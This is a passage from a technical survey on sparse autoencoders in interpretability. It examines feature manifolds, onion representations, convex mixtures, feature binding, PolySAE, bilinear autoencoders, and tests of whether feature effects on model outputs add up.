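Keeping the error below 1% everywhere takes 32 atoms if only one latent is active. Far fewer are enough if two latents are active, but adding more atoms still lowers the L1 penalty, because codes have smaller L1 norms when the atoms are closer together.

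The number of atoms also changes what a latent seems to mean. Suppose there are four atoms, and the latent for the one that points at Monday has a coefficient of 1 on Monday and 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday. A researcher who looks only at the strongest examples would label it "Monday", and would then have to explain why it responds to two other days. A coefficient of 0.62 could mean Tuesday, Sunday or a weak Monday, and the researcher would need to check the other latents to tell which.

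With seven atoms, each day of the week can have its own latent. The latents' labels would be accurate but would not show that the days form a cycle. With 24 atoms and a continuous representation of time, each latent would cover about 14 hours of the week. In each case, the reconstruction could be good even though no latent corresponds to the cyclic feature.

### Whether tiling uses up the dictionary

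If an SAE can always lower its loss by using more latents to represent a common feature, it may never learn rarer ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this for feature manifolds, the curves or surfaces that a feature's values form in activation space. They trained L1-penalised ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that extra latents lowered the loss slightly, until it levelled off after dozens of latents.

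They then modelled training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to assign to each feature. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and costs $L_i(n_i)$ when present, the best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

For a feature that is only ever absent or present at one strength, a single latent is enough and more bring no benefit. If all features are like this, $N$ latents find the $N$ most common ones. Now suppose instead that features become rarer as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

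$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the latents would increase the number of features found by only 62%. Even one common manifold can limit how many features an SAE finds. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

However, the problem largely disappeared when the points varied in distance from the origin. Adding latents then stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. The encoder may explain this, as in the earlier example with three atoms in a plane. On a circle of radius 1, a ReLU latent that subtracts 0.966 from its projection is active only on a 30-degree arc. At radius 2 the same latent is active over 122 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. TopK has no such limit, but Michaud and colleagues did not report this test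 for it.

They left open which case applies to real SAEs. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of latents in Gemma Scope, based on slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But their formula makes the slope equal to $-(1 + \alpha)$, so those slopes would imply a negative $\alpha$, which favours finding new features over finer tiling. Latent frequencies may also differ from those of the true features.

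If an SAE tiles a plane finely, many of its atoms should be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few latents with a neighbour that close in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above a cosine similarity of 0.97, but in the one SAE they checked, those neighbours were never active. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but it doesn't rule out coarse tiling, since seven atoms spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with their nearest neighbours.

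### Curved features in language models

Tiling does occur in practice. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line, and its activations for different counts lie along a curve in a few dimensions. Families of sparse features divide this curve into sections, much as place cells in animal brains respond to different locations. The researchers used interventions to check that the model relies on these representations.

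*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls as the distance between the values grows. A curve can have this property. A single direction whose length grew with the count would seem simpler, but it would give any two counts a cosine similarity of 1.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes each activation as a sum of points, one from each active manifold. It distinguishes three ways an SAE could represent such data. In capture, the same small group of atoms spans the whole manifold. In shattering, nearly separate sets of latents cover different parts of it. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole. The researchers built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, for which the natural setting was four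 active latents. TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, shattered them with fewer, and diluted them with more.

The researchers examined one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where concepts such as colour, age, temperature and year had smooth and often curved representations. They trained five types of SAE and picked, for each manifold, the latents that explained most of it. The explained variance kept rising as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. For years, some latents were active for a particular last digit, while others responded to the decade. Each of these latents gives some information about the year but does not show where it lies on the curve.

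Different sets of latents can tile the same curve and reconstruct it equally well, which offers another reason why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree. Consistent with this, latents from different SAEs generally matched poorly, but their codes for points on the same manifold matched well, which indicates that the SAEs captured the same curve with different latents.

Finding which latents belong to the same manifold is difficult. Cosine similarity between atoms revealed the weekday circle in GPT-2 but failed to group the latents for colours, days and temperature in Llama, where measures of which latents are active together did better. The GPT-2 and Llama results are compatible because seven atoms around a circle form a chain of similar neighbours, whereas three atoms at 120 degrees have negative similarities and would look unrelated. The Llama comparison used only three latents per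 manifold, so it would have missed such chains.

### Onion representations

A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and stores information about them in a single vector, its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks encoded a token's position in the magnitude of its vector, a scheme the researchers called an onion representation because the positions form layers.

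A simplified version has two tokens, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$. The state is the vector of the first token in the sequence plus one tenth of the vector of the second.

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

No single direction encodes whether the second token is A. A linear reading $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ would need to be higher for "A, A" and "B, A" than for "A, B", but "A, A" requires $w_1 > w_2$ and "B, A" requires $w_2 > w_1$. The network can still repeat the sequence. It outputs the token with the largest component, receives that token as its next input, and removes it from the state. The next token then has the largest component.

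Csordás and colleagues arrived at this explanation after two others had failed. They first looked for a separate subspace for each position. To test for one, they learned a rotation of the state, swapped the dimensions assigned to a position with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network's output changed accordingly. They next tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the onion hypothesis, they replaced a token at position $j$ by changing the state $h$ to

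$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}),$$

where $e$ is a learned vector for each token, $s_j$ is a learned scale for each position, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The table shows how often each intervention gave the right output.

| Size of the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
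| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion intervention also worked on large networks that had a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses magnitude. The evidence that the small networks use magnitude is stronger because the linear methods failed on them. Those methods succeeded on small control networks that received no feedback from their own outputs, so the size of the state doesn't explain the failure. Further evidence comes from networks with 64 dimensions, where a linear probe and a small non-linear network both failed to decode the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

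More flexible interventions would have been less convincing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that the maps used in such tests may learn the task themselves, and reports that non-linear maps gave near-perfect results throughout a network's training. The onion intervention is much more restricted, with about 2,200 adjustable parameters for a 64-dimensional state.

This is the clearest known violation of the linear representation hypothesis, because scaling a feature's vector changes which feature it represents, not just how intense the feature is. In the simplified example, shrinking the vector for "A in first position" to a tenth of its size produces "A in second position" rather than a weaker version of the same feature. The representation is still additive, since the state is a sum of token vectors and the intervention works by adding and subtracting them. In the trained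 networks, each token corresponds only approximately to a single direction, because $s_j$ can scale each dimension differently.

An SAE could reconstruct such states and still be misleading, because whether its latent for A is active would show only that A occurs somewhere in the sequence. A's position would depend on the exact size of the coefficient. If a threshold removed the smaller component from the state $(1, 0.1)$, the SAE would explain 99% of the squared length but lose half of the sequence.

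It is unclear whether onion representations matter outside these networks. Csordás and colleagues found them to be the only solution at state sizes of 48 and 64, on one artificial task that allows tokens to be read in order. They suspected that similar codes could emerge in transformers and other architectures but did not test this. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports signs that, in transformers with standard layer normalisation, the length of the activation carries information about a word's depth in the sentence structure, but it presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, it would not show that transformers store several items in layers along the same direction.

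### Sums of convex mixtures

For image models, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, proposed that activations are sums of mixtures. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the mathematical term for adding every point of one set to every point of another. The network has a fixed list of prototypes, divided into groups, and each activation is

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} \sum_{j \in g} z_j a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j \in g} z_j = 1 \ \text{ for each } g \in S .$$

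Here $S$ is the small set of active groups and $a_j$ is a prototype. For an image patch showing a rabbit, one group might contribute a mixture of animals, another a position in the image, and a third a distance from the camera.

An SAE can represent the same weighted sum of prototypes, because the weights are non-negative and the prototypes are fixed vectors. But each coefficient would then be a share of a mixture. Making a patch more rabbit-like would take weight from other animals, and the rabbit's share could not exceed 1. This breaks the assumption that a feature's intensity is the scale of its vector, although contributions from different groups still add. This mixture structure would also explain why steering often stops working when researchers push an activation too far along an atom, since the activation leaves the region that the network normally uses.

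Part of the argument comes from the architecture. Each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads, so attention automatically produces sums of mixtures. However, the averaged vectors come from the image being processed and change with it. The hypothesis requires prototypes that stay the same across images, which the attention argument does not establish.

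Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on DINOv2 and described their results as preliminary. In one test, mixtures of about ten prototypes per image reconstructed the patches as well as an SAE with 32,000 atoms and eight active latents per patch. The prototypes had an advantage because they were fitted to each image, whereas the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of ten points lie in at most nine dimensions, so nine principal components plus a mean could fit at least as well. The result therefore shows that the patches of one image vary in few dimensions, which an ordinary linear model could also explain. However, the prototypes fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts.

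In another test, straight lines between two activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. Fel and colleagues took this as support for the hypothesis. But a sum of fixed convex regions is also convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different patches use different groups, or if real activations fill only part of the sum.

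Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be impossible to identify the groups from the activations of one layer. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles. Fel and colleagues proved that such decompositions are generally not unique and suggested using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between them.

### The cases against the three assumptions

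None of these cases is evidence against addition itself, but most of the experiments assumed addition or did not test it. Sums of one-dimensional features also do not explain feature binding, how a network represents which properties belong to which object.

| Case | One dimension per feature | Intensity as scaling | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for days and months in language models | Fails | Compatible, with radius as intensity | Compatible, but not tested between features |
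| Curved manifolds, such as character counts | Fails | Unclear, since position on the curve gives the value | Assumed, not tested |
| Onion representations in small GRUs | No separate direction for a token at a given position | Fails, since size gives the position | Holds approximately |
| Convex mixtures in DINOv2 (a proposal) | Fails, since a feature can be a region | Fails, since the weights in a group add up to 1 | Holds between groups, by hypothesis |

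## Combinations of features that a sum cannot express

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the features "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". So does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. If a network represented each picture as the sum of its feature directions, both would have the activation

$$a_{\text{red}} + a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}} + a_{\text{circle}},$$

and no later layer could tell which shape was red. This is called the binding problem. It arises even if every feature has a single direction and all of them add exactly, because a sum doesn't record which terms belong together. A network that can tell the pictures apart must store something more. Whether its activations are still sparse sums of fixed directions depends on how it does so.

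### Ways to bind features

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the mechanisms that researchers have proposed. The simplest gives each feature a separate copy for each role. Let $x$ be the sum of features for the first object and $y$ the sum for the second. With two fixed matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$, the network stores

$$r = M_1 x + M_2 y .$$

"Red" now has the direction $M_1 a_{\text{red}}$ if the first object is red and $M_2 a_{\text{red}}$ if the second is, so the two pictures have different activations. These are still weighted sums of fixed vectors, but the dictionary needs $2m$ atoms for $m$ features. If the matrices are random rotations, the copies are nearly perpendicular, so a projection can recover each one, though with more interference because twice as many directions share the space. Applying the same formula repeatedly can represent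 a tree, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each level doubles the number of copies, so a feature three levels down has eight copies.

Transformers could plausibly work this way, because each attention head multiplies information from other tokens by its own matrix and adds the result to the activation. But these matrices have low rank and may not keep the copies apart.

An SAE that recovered all the terms would then have several latents for one concept, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. They describe a hypothetical layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to each token. A probe trained to detect toxic text from a harmless final word would find the copied "toxic" feature, not the original. If the model's next word depended more on the original, subtracting the copy would do little to make the output less toxic. The best direction for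 detecting a property could therefore differ from the best direction for controlling it. They offer this as speculation, but suggest that finding a single matrix that maps many latents onto their apparent duplicates would be strong evidence for role-specific copies.

A second mechanism, the tensor product, stores pairs. The outer product $xy^\top$ is a table of every entry of $x$ multiplied by every entry of $y$. If $x$ describes an object's colour and $y$ its shape, adding the tables for the two objects keeps red with square and blue with circle. The table has $n^2$ entries, so a network would need a fixed linear map $\pi$ to compress it into $n$ dimensions. With $x = \sum_i s_i a_i$ and $y = \sum_j t_j a_j$, the result is

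$$r = \sum_{i,j} s_i t_j\, \pi(a_i a_j^\top).$$

This too is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with one atom for each pair of features and the product of their strengths as its coefficient. But 1,000 features could need a million atoms, compared with 2,000 for role-specific copies. Many pairs would also be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each part may be common enough to find but the combination is not. Evidence that real networks use tensor products is mixed. One study of CLIP found largely negative results, while another study found signs of such structure in recurrent networks.

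Language models can also bind features across tokens. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that tokens that belong together have similar components in a particular subspace, as if they shared a label. This label can add to the token's other features. But labels may be effectively random from one text to the next, so no atom would have a stable meaning as a label. A few atoms could span the subspace, but we could interpret their coefficients only by comparing them with those of other tokens.

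| Mechanism | What the network stores for a red square and a blue circle | Atoms for $m$ features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Red, square, blue, circle | $m$, but the binding is lost |
| Role-specific copies | Red-1, square-1, blue-2, circle-2 | $2m$ |
| Tensor product | Red-with-square, blue-with-circle | Up to $m^2$ |
| Shared labels | Red and square with one label, blue and circle with another | $m$, plus enough to span the label subspace |

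### Separate features or one feature per combination

Whether a network stores "red" and "square" separately or stores "red square" as one feature affects what later layers can compute. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) compares the options using units that are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, a network could use 16 units, one for each coloured shape, or 8 units, one for each colour and one for each shape. It could also use 4 units and give each coloured shape its own on-off pattern.

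The code with 16 units can represent several objects at once without confusing them. A linear readout can also pick out any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. A linear readout cannot pick out this set if colours and shapes have separate units. Suppose its weights are $w_b$ and $w_w$ for the colours and $w_c$ and $w_t$ for the shapes. Then $w_b + w_c$ and $w_w + w_t$ must both be above a threshold, while $w_b + w_t$ and $w_w + w_c$ must both be below it. This is impossible because the two pairs have the same total.

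The code with separate features is much easier to understand, because each new property adds a few parts instead of multiplying their number.

Olah uses "composition" to mean representing things with separate features, and argues that it competes with superposition for space. Four on-off units have 16 states, which can represent either every combination of four features or 16 items that occur only one at a time. Identifying which of the 16 items is present generally requires a non-linear operation. Sparse features allow a compromise, because most of their combinations hardly ever occur and the network can reuse those states for other features.

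Activations can be exactly additive whether "red square" is one feature or two, so additivity can't be used to distinguish the two cases. A linear probe can't be used either, because in the code with 16 units, it can detect red by adding up the four units for red shapes, even though the network has no separate feature for red. The features an SAE learns are also unreliable evidence, since its sparsity penalty can favour merged atoms even when the network adds separate features.

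A network could also do both, adding the vectors for "red" and "square" plus a third vector that appears only when the two occur together.

### A decoder with product terms

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, designed an SAE for this mixed case. The encoder is the usual one, but the decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of latents:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, d_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, d_{ijk} .$$

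The vector $d_{ij}$ enters the reconstruction only if latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. Training also sets the numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE.

The SAEs in the experiments have 16,384 latents and so about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE therefore builds the pair vectors from a small set of shared directions $c_1, \dots, c_R$, with $R = 64$ for GPT-2 Small. Each latent $i$ has $R$ numbers $u_{i1}, \dots, u_{iR}$. The decoder computes the weighted sums $p_r = \sum_i u_{ir} z_i$, squares them, and uses the squares as coefficients of the shared directions:

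$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} p_r^2\, c_r = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j \Big( \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ir} u_{jr}\, c_r \Big).$$

The expression in brackets is $d_{ij}$. The triples work the same way, with cubes instead of squares. For GPT-2 Small, this low-rank form adds only about 3% to the parameter count.

It also gives every pair of latents a vector, even if the two are never active together. The sum includes the cases where $i = j$, so a latent that is active alone contributes $z_i d_i + \lambda_2 z_i^2 d_{ii}$, plus a cubic term. The direction of this contribution can change as the latent's activation increases. The extra terms can therefore improve the fit without representing any combination of features.

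The main example is the word "Starbucks" in a text about beer brewed with espresso. Two PolySAE latents are active on that word, one for "star" and one for coffee and tea, and Koromilas and colleagues interpret their product as the brand. An ordinary SAE instead activated a latent associated with Apple and Google. Koromilas and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE with separate latents for "star" and "coffee" could not distinguish the company from a text that mentions both.

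Suppose, for example, that the atoms for "star" and "coffee" are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the product term adds $(0, 0, 1)$ when both have strength 1. The activation for "Starbucks" is then $(1, 1, 1)$, which no weighted sum of the first two atoms can equal. An ordinary SAE can still represent it by adding $(0, 0, 1)$ as a third atom, or by using a single atom in the direction $(1, 1, 1)$. As with the separate feature for French questions, this keeps the activation additive but requires an atom that stands for a combination.

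Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large enough SAE can give "Starbucks" its own atom and reconstruct the activations well. They object that a dedicated atom hides how the network builds "Starbucks" from simpler parts. This is a reason to prefer a different description, but it doesn't show that a sum can't express the activation. It is also uncertain whether "star" is one of the parts, since the latent may only respond to the spelling.

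### Better latents but similar errors

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. They used TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions with 64 active latents on each model, for 12 pairings in total. To measure how well latents matched human categories, they tried to predict each label in six text classification datasets, including ones on languages and product reviews, from a single latent.

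PolySAE raised the mean F1 by about 8 points. The average gain was 11.7 points on GPT-2 Small but only 3.3 on Gemma, the largest model. When the classifiers could use five latents instead of one, PolySAE's average lead fell to about 5.5 points, as calculated from the reported improvements, and the ordinary TopK SAE came out ahead on Gemma. So part of PolySAE's advantage is that it concentrates in one latent information that an ordinary SAE spreads over several.

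These scores depend only on the coefficients, which come from the same kind of encoder in both methods. They show that training with a different decoder led to more useful latents, but not that the activations contain products. Another part of the design could be responsible for the improvement. For example, requiring the columns of $u_{ir}$ to be perpendicular and of length 1 raised the F1 on GPT-2 Small by 2.9 points. Training a linear decoder with the same constraint would show how much of the improvement depends on the products.

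PolySAE also produced Wasserstein distances between the classes' coefficient distributions that were 2 to 10 times larger. This distance grows in proportion to the size of the coefficients, so larger coefficients alone could increase it.

Reconstruction error is a more direct test. If activations contained product terms that ordinary SAEs missed, we would expect PolySAE to reduce the error. Instead, PolySAE's error was higher in seven of the 12 pairings, the same in two, and lower in three, all Matryoshka versions. The differences were mostly small, and replacing the activations with PolySAE's reconstructions affected the models' predictions about as much as using the ordinary SAEs' reconstructions.

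PolySAE can represent everything an ordinary SAE can, so with ideal training its error should never be higher. The higher errors may therefore mean that PolySAE is harder to train, which could also hide a small benefit from the products. The ordinary SAEs might also have had enough latents to represent the common combinations separately. Still, the results give little reason to think that a sum of atoms from a dictionary of 16,384 misses much that products could capture.

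A harder test would use combinations missing from the training data. A list of atoms contains no vector for a new pair, but PolySAE computes one from what it has learned about each latent. Researchers could remove every text about Starbucks, train both methods on the rest, and compare their errors on the removed texts. They could also check whether the extra vector becomes four times as long when both latents double in strength. It should if it comes from a product term, but a dedicated atom can have any strength.

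### Do the interactions mean anything?

A decoder could learn product terms that only reflect which latents often occur together. To check this, Koromilas and colleagues measured the strength of each interaction by the length of its vector, $|\lambda_2|\,\lVert d_{ij}\rVert$, and compared it with the number of tokens on which both latents were active. The correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between the latents' coefficients in an ordinary SAE.

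The baseline makes the contrast look more informative than it is. Covariance is calculated from the coefficients on the data, so we'd expect it to reflect how often latents are active together, while interaction strength is calculated from the decoder's weights. The overlap between an ordinary SAE's atoms would be a fairer baseline, since it also depends only on weights. A correlation near zero shows that the interactions don't just reflect co-occurrence, but random vectors would give a similar result.

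Koromilas and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini 70,000 pairs of latents with non-negligible interactions. For each pair, the model saw the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and some sentences in which both were active, and rated how well the sentences matched the combined concept. It scored 8,550 pairs, or 12%, above 0.9 out of 1. The prompt did not show what $d_{ij}$ adds to the activation, so two latents for "Canada" and "oil" could score highly on a sentence about a Canadian pipeline even if their interaction vector were meaningless. Scores for pairs with weak interactions, or for pairs from an ordinary SAE, would provide the missing baseline.

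In the last test, the researchers steered GPT-2 with 27 combined concepts drawn from their PolySAE examples. For each concept, they added a multiple of $d_i + d_j$ to the model's activations and measured how highly it ranked a target word. When they used the latents for Canada and oil, the model continued a prompt about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". Compared with no steering, PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank in 230 of 324 combinations of concept and prompt, and worsened it in three. They also did better than an ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts.

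But $d_i + d_j$ is a sum of two atoms, and the intervention did not include the pair vector $d_{ij}$. The experiment shows that PolySAE's individual atoms can be useful for steering, but it does not test their interactions. If anything, it suggests that adding two atoms can be enough to produce a combined concept. Researchers could test the interactions by adding $d_{ij}$ by itself, or by comparing steering with and without it.

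### Autoencoders that reconstruct products

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the products in the encoder. Each latent multiplies two projections of the activation, $z_i = \langle l_i, x\rangle\langle r_i, x\rangle$, and the decoder reconstructs the table $xx^\top$ instead of $x$. The reconstruction is still a weighted sum of fixed atoms, but each atom is now a table of products. If two features $a$ and $b$ add up to the activation $x = a + b$, then

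$$xx^\top = aa^\top + bb^\top + (ab^\top + ba^\top).$$

The term in brackets appears only when both features are present. With 10 active features, the table contains 10 terms for single features and 45 for pairs. So features that add in the activation do not add in the table, and a sparse sum in one space may not be sparse in the other. Because the method reconstructs the table rather than the activation, its reconstruction errors are hard to compare with those of an ordinary SAE. It also cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite, because $x$ and $-x$ give the same table.

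Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on a layer of Qwen3-0.6B and inspected about 50 groups of latents that interacted strongly. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half of the groups had some additional non-linear structure, such as a ring for the first digits of years. They chose the groups using a measure intended to find such structure, so this share is weak evidence of how common the structure is in the network.

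A follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), compared three versions of the autoencoder on a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. The simplest latents square a single projection, composite latents combine a few squared projections, and the most general latents can combine any number. In every layer tested, the error was lowest for the most general latents and highest for the simplest. The researchers took this as evidence of structure that single directions miss. However, each version is more flexible than the one before, so we would expect this order for almost any data.

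Individual latents agreed by only 15–50% between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, while the subspaces they spanned agreed by over 90% when the penalties were similar. As with ordinary SAEs, the overall structure is more reproducible than the individual latents. Neither paper tests whether the language model uses the latents. Most of their examples are of features that occupy several dimensions. Such features can still add to each other, so these examples provide little evidence about how networks bind separate features.

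### Predicting the autoencoder's errors

If sums miss interactions between features, products of an SAE's coefficients should help predict its reconstruction error. Claflin (2026) tested this in *Feature Integration Spaces* on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using an SAE with 50,000 latents. He proposed that networks store the identities of features and their relationships in the same activations. To capture both, he added a factorisation machine, which combines a weighted sum of its inputs with products of pairs of inputs.

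When he trained the SAE first and the factorisation machine afterwards, the error fell by 23.4%. But the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%. A linear correction keeps the reconstruction additive. If the correction adds $z_i w_i$ for latent $i$, then

$$z_i d_i + z_i w_i = z_i\,(d_i + w_i),$$

which is the same as replacing the atom $d_i$ with $d_i + w_i$. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from something that an ordinary SAE could have done with better atoms. The comparison also used only the SAE's 250 strongest latents, so the linear part may have made up for some of the latents left out.

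Training both parts together reduced the error by 41.3%, from 0.275 to 0.162. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its predictions changed. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. The products therefore added only one percentage point to the linear part's reduction, and Claflin acknowledges that the benefits of the two parts largely overlap.

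He also tested whether interactions affect the model's output. From 7,500 interaction features, he chose one that responded strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. He set it to different values and measured the model's scores for formal and casual words with high or low emotion. The feature's effect on one property depended on the other ($p = 0.027$, a result that would occur by chance about once in 37 tests). Because this is one selected feature in one model, it is much weaker evidence than PolySAE's comparisons across four models. However, the test intervenes on the interaction itself, which PolySAE's steering test does not.

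## Whether the effects of features on the output add up

The last of the four claims is that the joint effect of several features on the output equals the sum of their separate effects. This depends on how later layers process the activation, so it can fail even if the activation is an exact sum and an SAE recovers every term.

### When effects are certain to add

Let $h$ be the activation at the SAE's layer and $y(h)$ some output, such as the logit of a word (the score that a language model gives it as the next word, before turning the scores into probabilities). Effects are certain to add if $y$ is affine over all the activations in the test, which means that

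$$y(h) = c + \langle w, h\rangle$$

for a fixed number $c$ and a fixed vector $w$. Adding $z_i d_i$ to the activation then changes $y$ by $z_i\langle w, d_i\rangle$, whatever else the activation contains. The atoms need not be the true terms for this, since any set of vectors would have additive effects.

Without this condition, whether the effects add depends on the atoms. If $y = h_1^2 + h_2^2$, the effects of adding $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $h$ add up, because the function squares each entry separately. But starting from $h = 0$, adding $(1, 0)$ raises $y$ by 1 and adding $(1, 1)$ raises it by 2, while adding both vectors raises it by 5 rather than 3.

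Transformers contain several operations that are not affine. Normalisation, for example, divides the activation by a measure of its length, so a feature that lengthens the activation weakens the others. Suppose the activation is $(0, 0, 1)$ and $y$ is the sum of its first two entries after division by the length. Adding either $(1, 0, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 0)$ raises $y$ from 0 to 0.71. Adding both raises it to 1.15, which is less than the 1.41 that the separate increases sum to, even though the two vectors are perpendicular.

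An attention head multiplies the value it computes from a token by a weight, and both can depend on the features at that token. If one feature doubles the weight and another doubles the value, each alone doubles the head's contribution, but together they quadruple it. The layers between attention steps apply functions like ReLU, which can block a feature's effect unless another feature is present, as in the French-question example.

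### Methods that add effects

Linear attribution estimates the effect of each latent as $z_i\langle \nabla y(h), d_i\rangle$, where $\nabla y(h)$ is the gradient of the output at the current activation. This assumes that the slope along $d_i$ stays constant as $z_i$ is reduced to zero. Circuit graphs chain such estimates across layers. Anthropic's attribution graphs make the direct effect of one latent on another linear by holding attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The direct effects then add up exactly in the frozen model, but removing a latent from the real model also changes the attention weights and normalisation factors.

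People also add effects when they interpret latents one at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey gave a reason for doing so in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), which treats an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the code, and the receiver rebuilds the activation with the decoder. With $L_0$ active latents out of $m$ and $B$ bits per coefficient, the message takes at most about

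$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per coefficient, this is 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376, though it would avoid the SAE's reconstruction error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer SAEs with short messages, but only if people can understand each latent separately. They call this requirement independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a code and $e(z_i)$ the explanation of one latent, then

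$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

Summing explanations means listing them if they are descriptions in words, and adding vectors if they are activations. Additivity matters in practice because 25,000 latents form 312 million pairs, far too many for anyone to study.

If the explanation is the reconstructed activation, this requirement is the same as additive reconstruction, and a linear decoder meets it automatically. But Ayonrinde and colleagues also say that a researcher can then understand the effect of an intervention on one latent without considering the others. That would require the equation to hold when the network's output replaces the reconstruction, which a linear decoder does not ensure.

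### Measuring how far effects are from a sum

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala directly tested whether the effects of features on the output add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 latents with the largest coefficients at one layer and token position, removed different subsets of their contributions $z_i d_i$ from the activation, and ran the rest of the model. They kept everything else in the activation fixed, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gave the original activation.

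Let $g(S)$ be the model's response when it keeps the subset $S$. The researchers fitted a sum of single effects,

$$\hat g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i ,$$

and defined the first-order SAE Additivity Residual as the share of the variance that the best such sum leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\big(g(S) - \hat g(S)\big)^2}{\operatorname{variance\ of}\ g(S)} .$$

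Every subset of the 16 latents counts equally. There are 65,536 subsets, so they sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the sum on 256 of them and measured the residual on the other 128.

To see how the measure works, suppose the response is 0 with neither of two latents, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both.

| Latents kept | Response | Best-fitting sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
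| A only | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| B only | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The mean squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the response is 1.1875, so $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is about 5%. Yet the joint effect is 3, which is 50% more than the sum of the separate effects.

The fit hides this because $\theta_i$ is a latent's average effect over all subsets of the other latents, rather than its effect on its own. In the table, latent A adds 1 when B is absent and 2 when B is present, so its fitted effect is 1.5.

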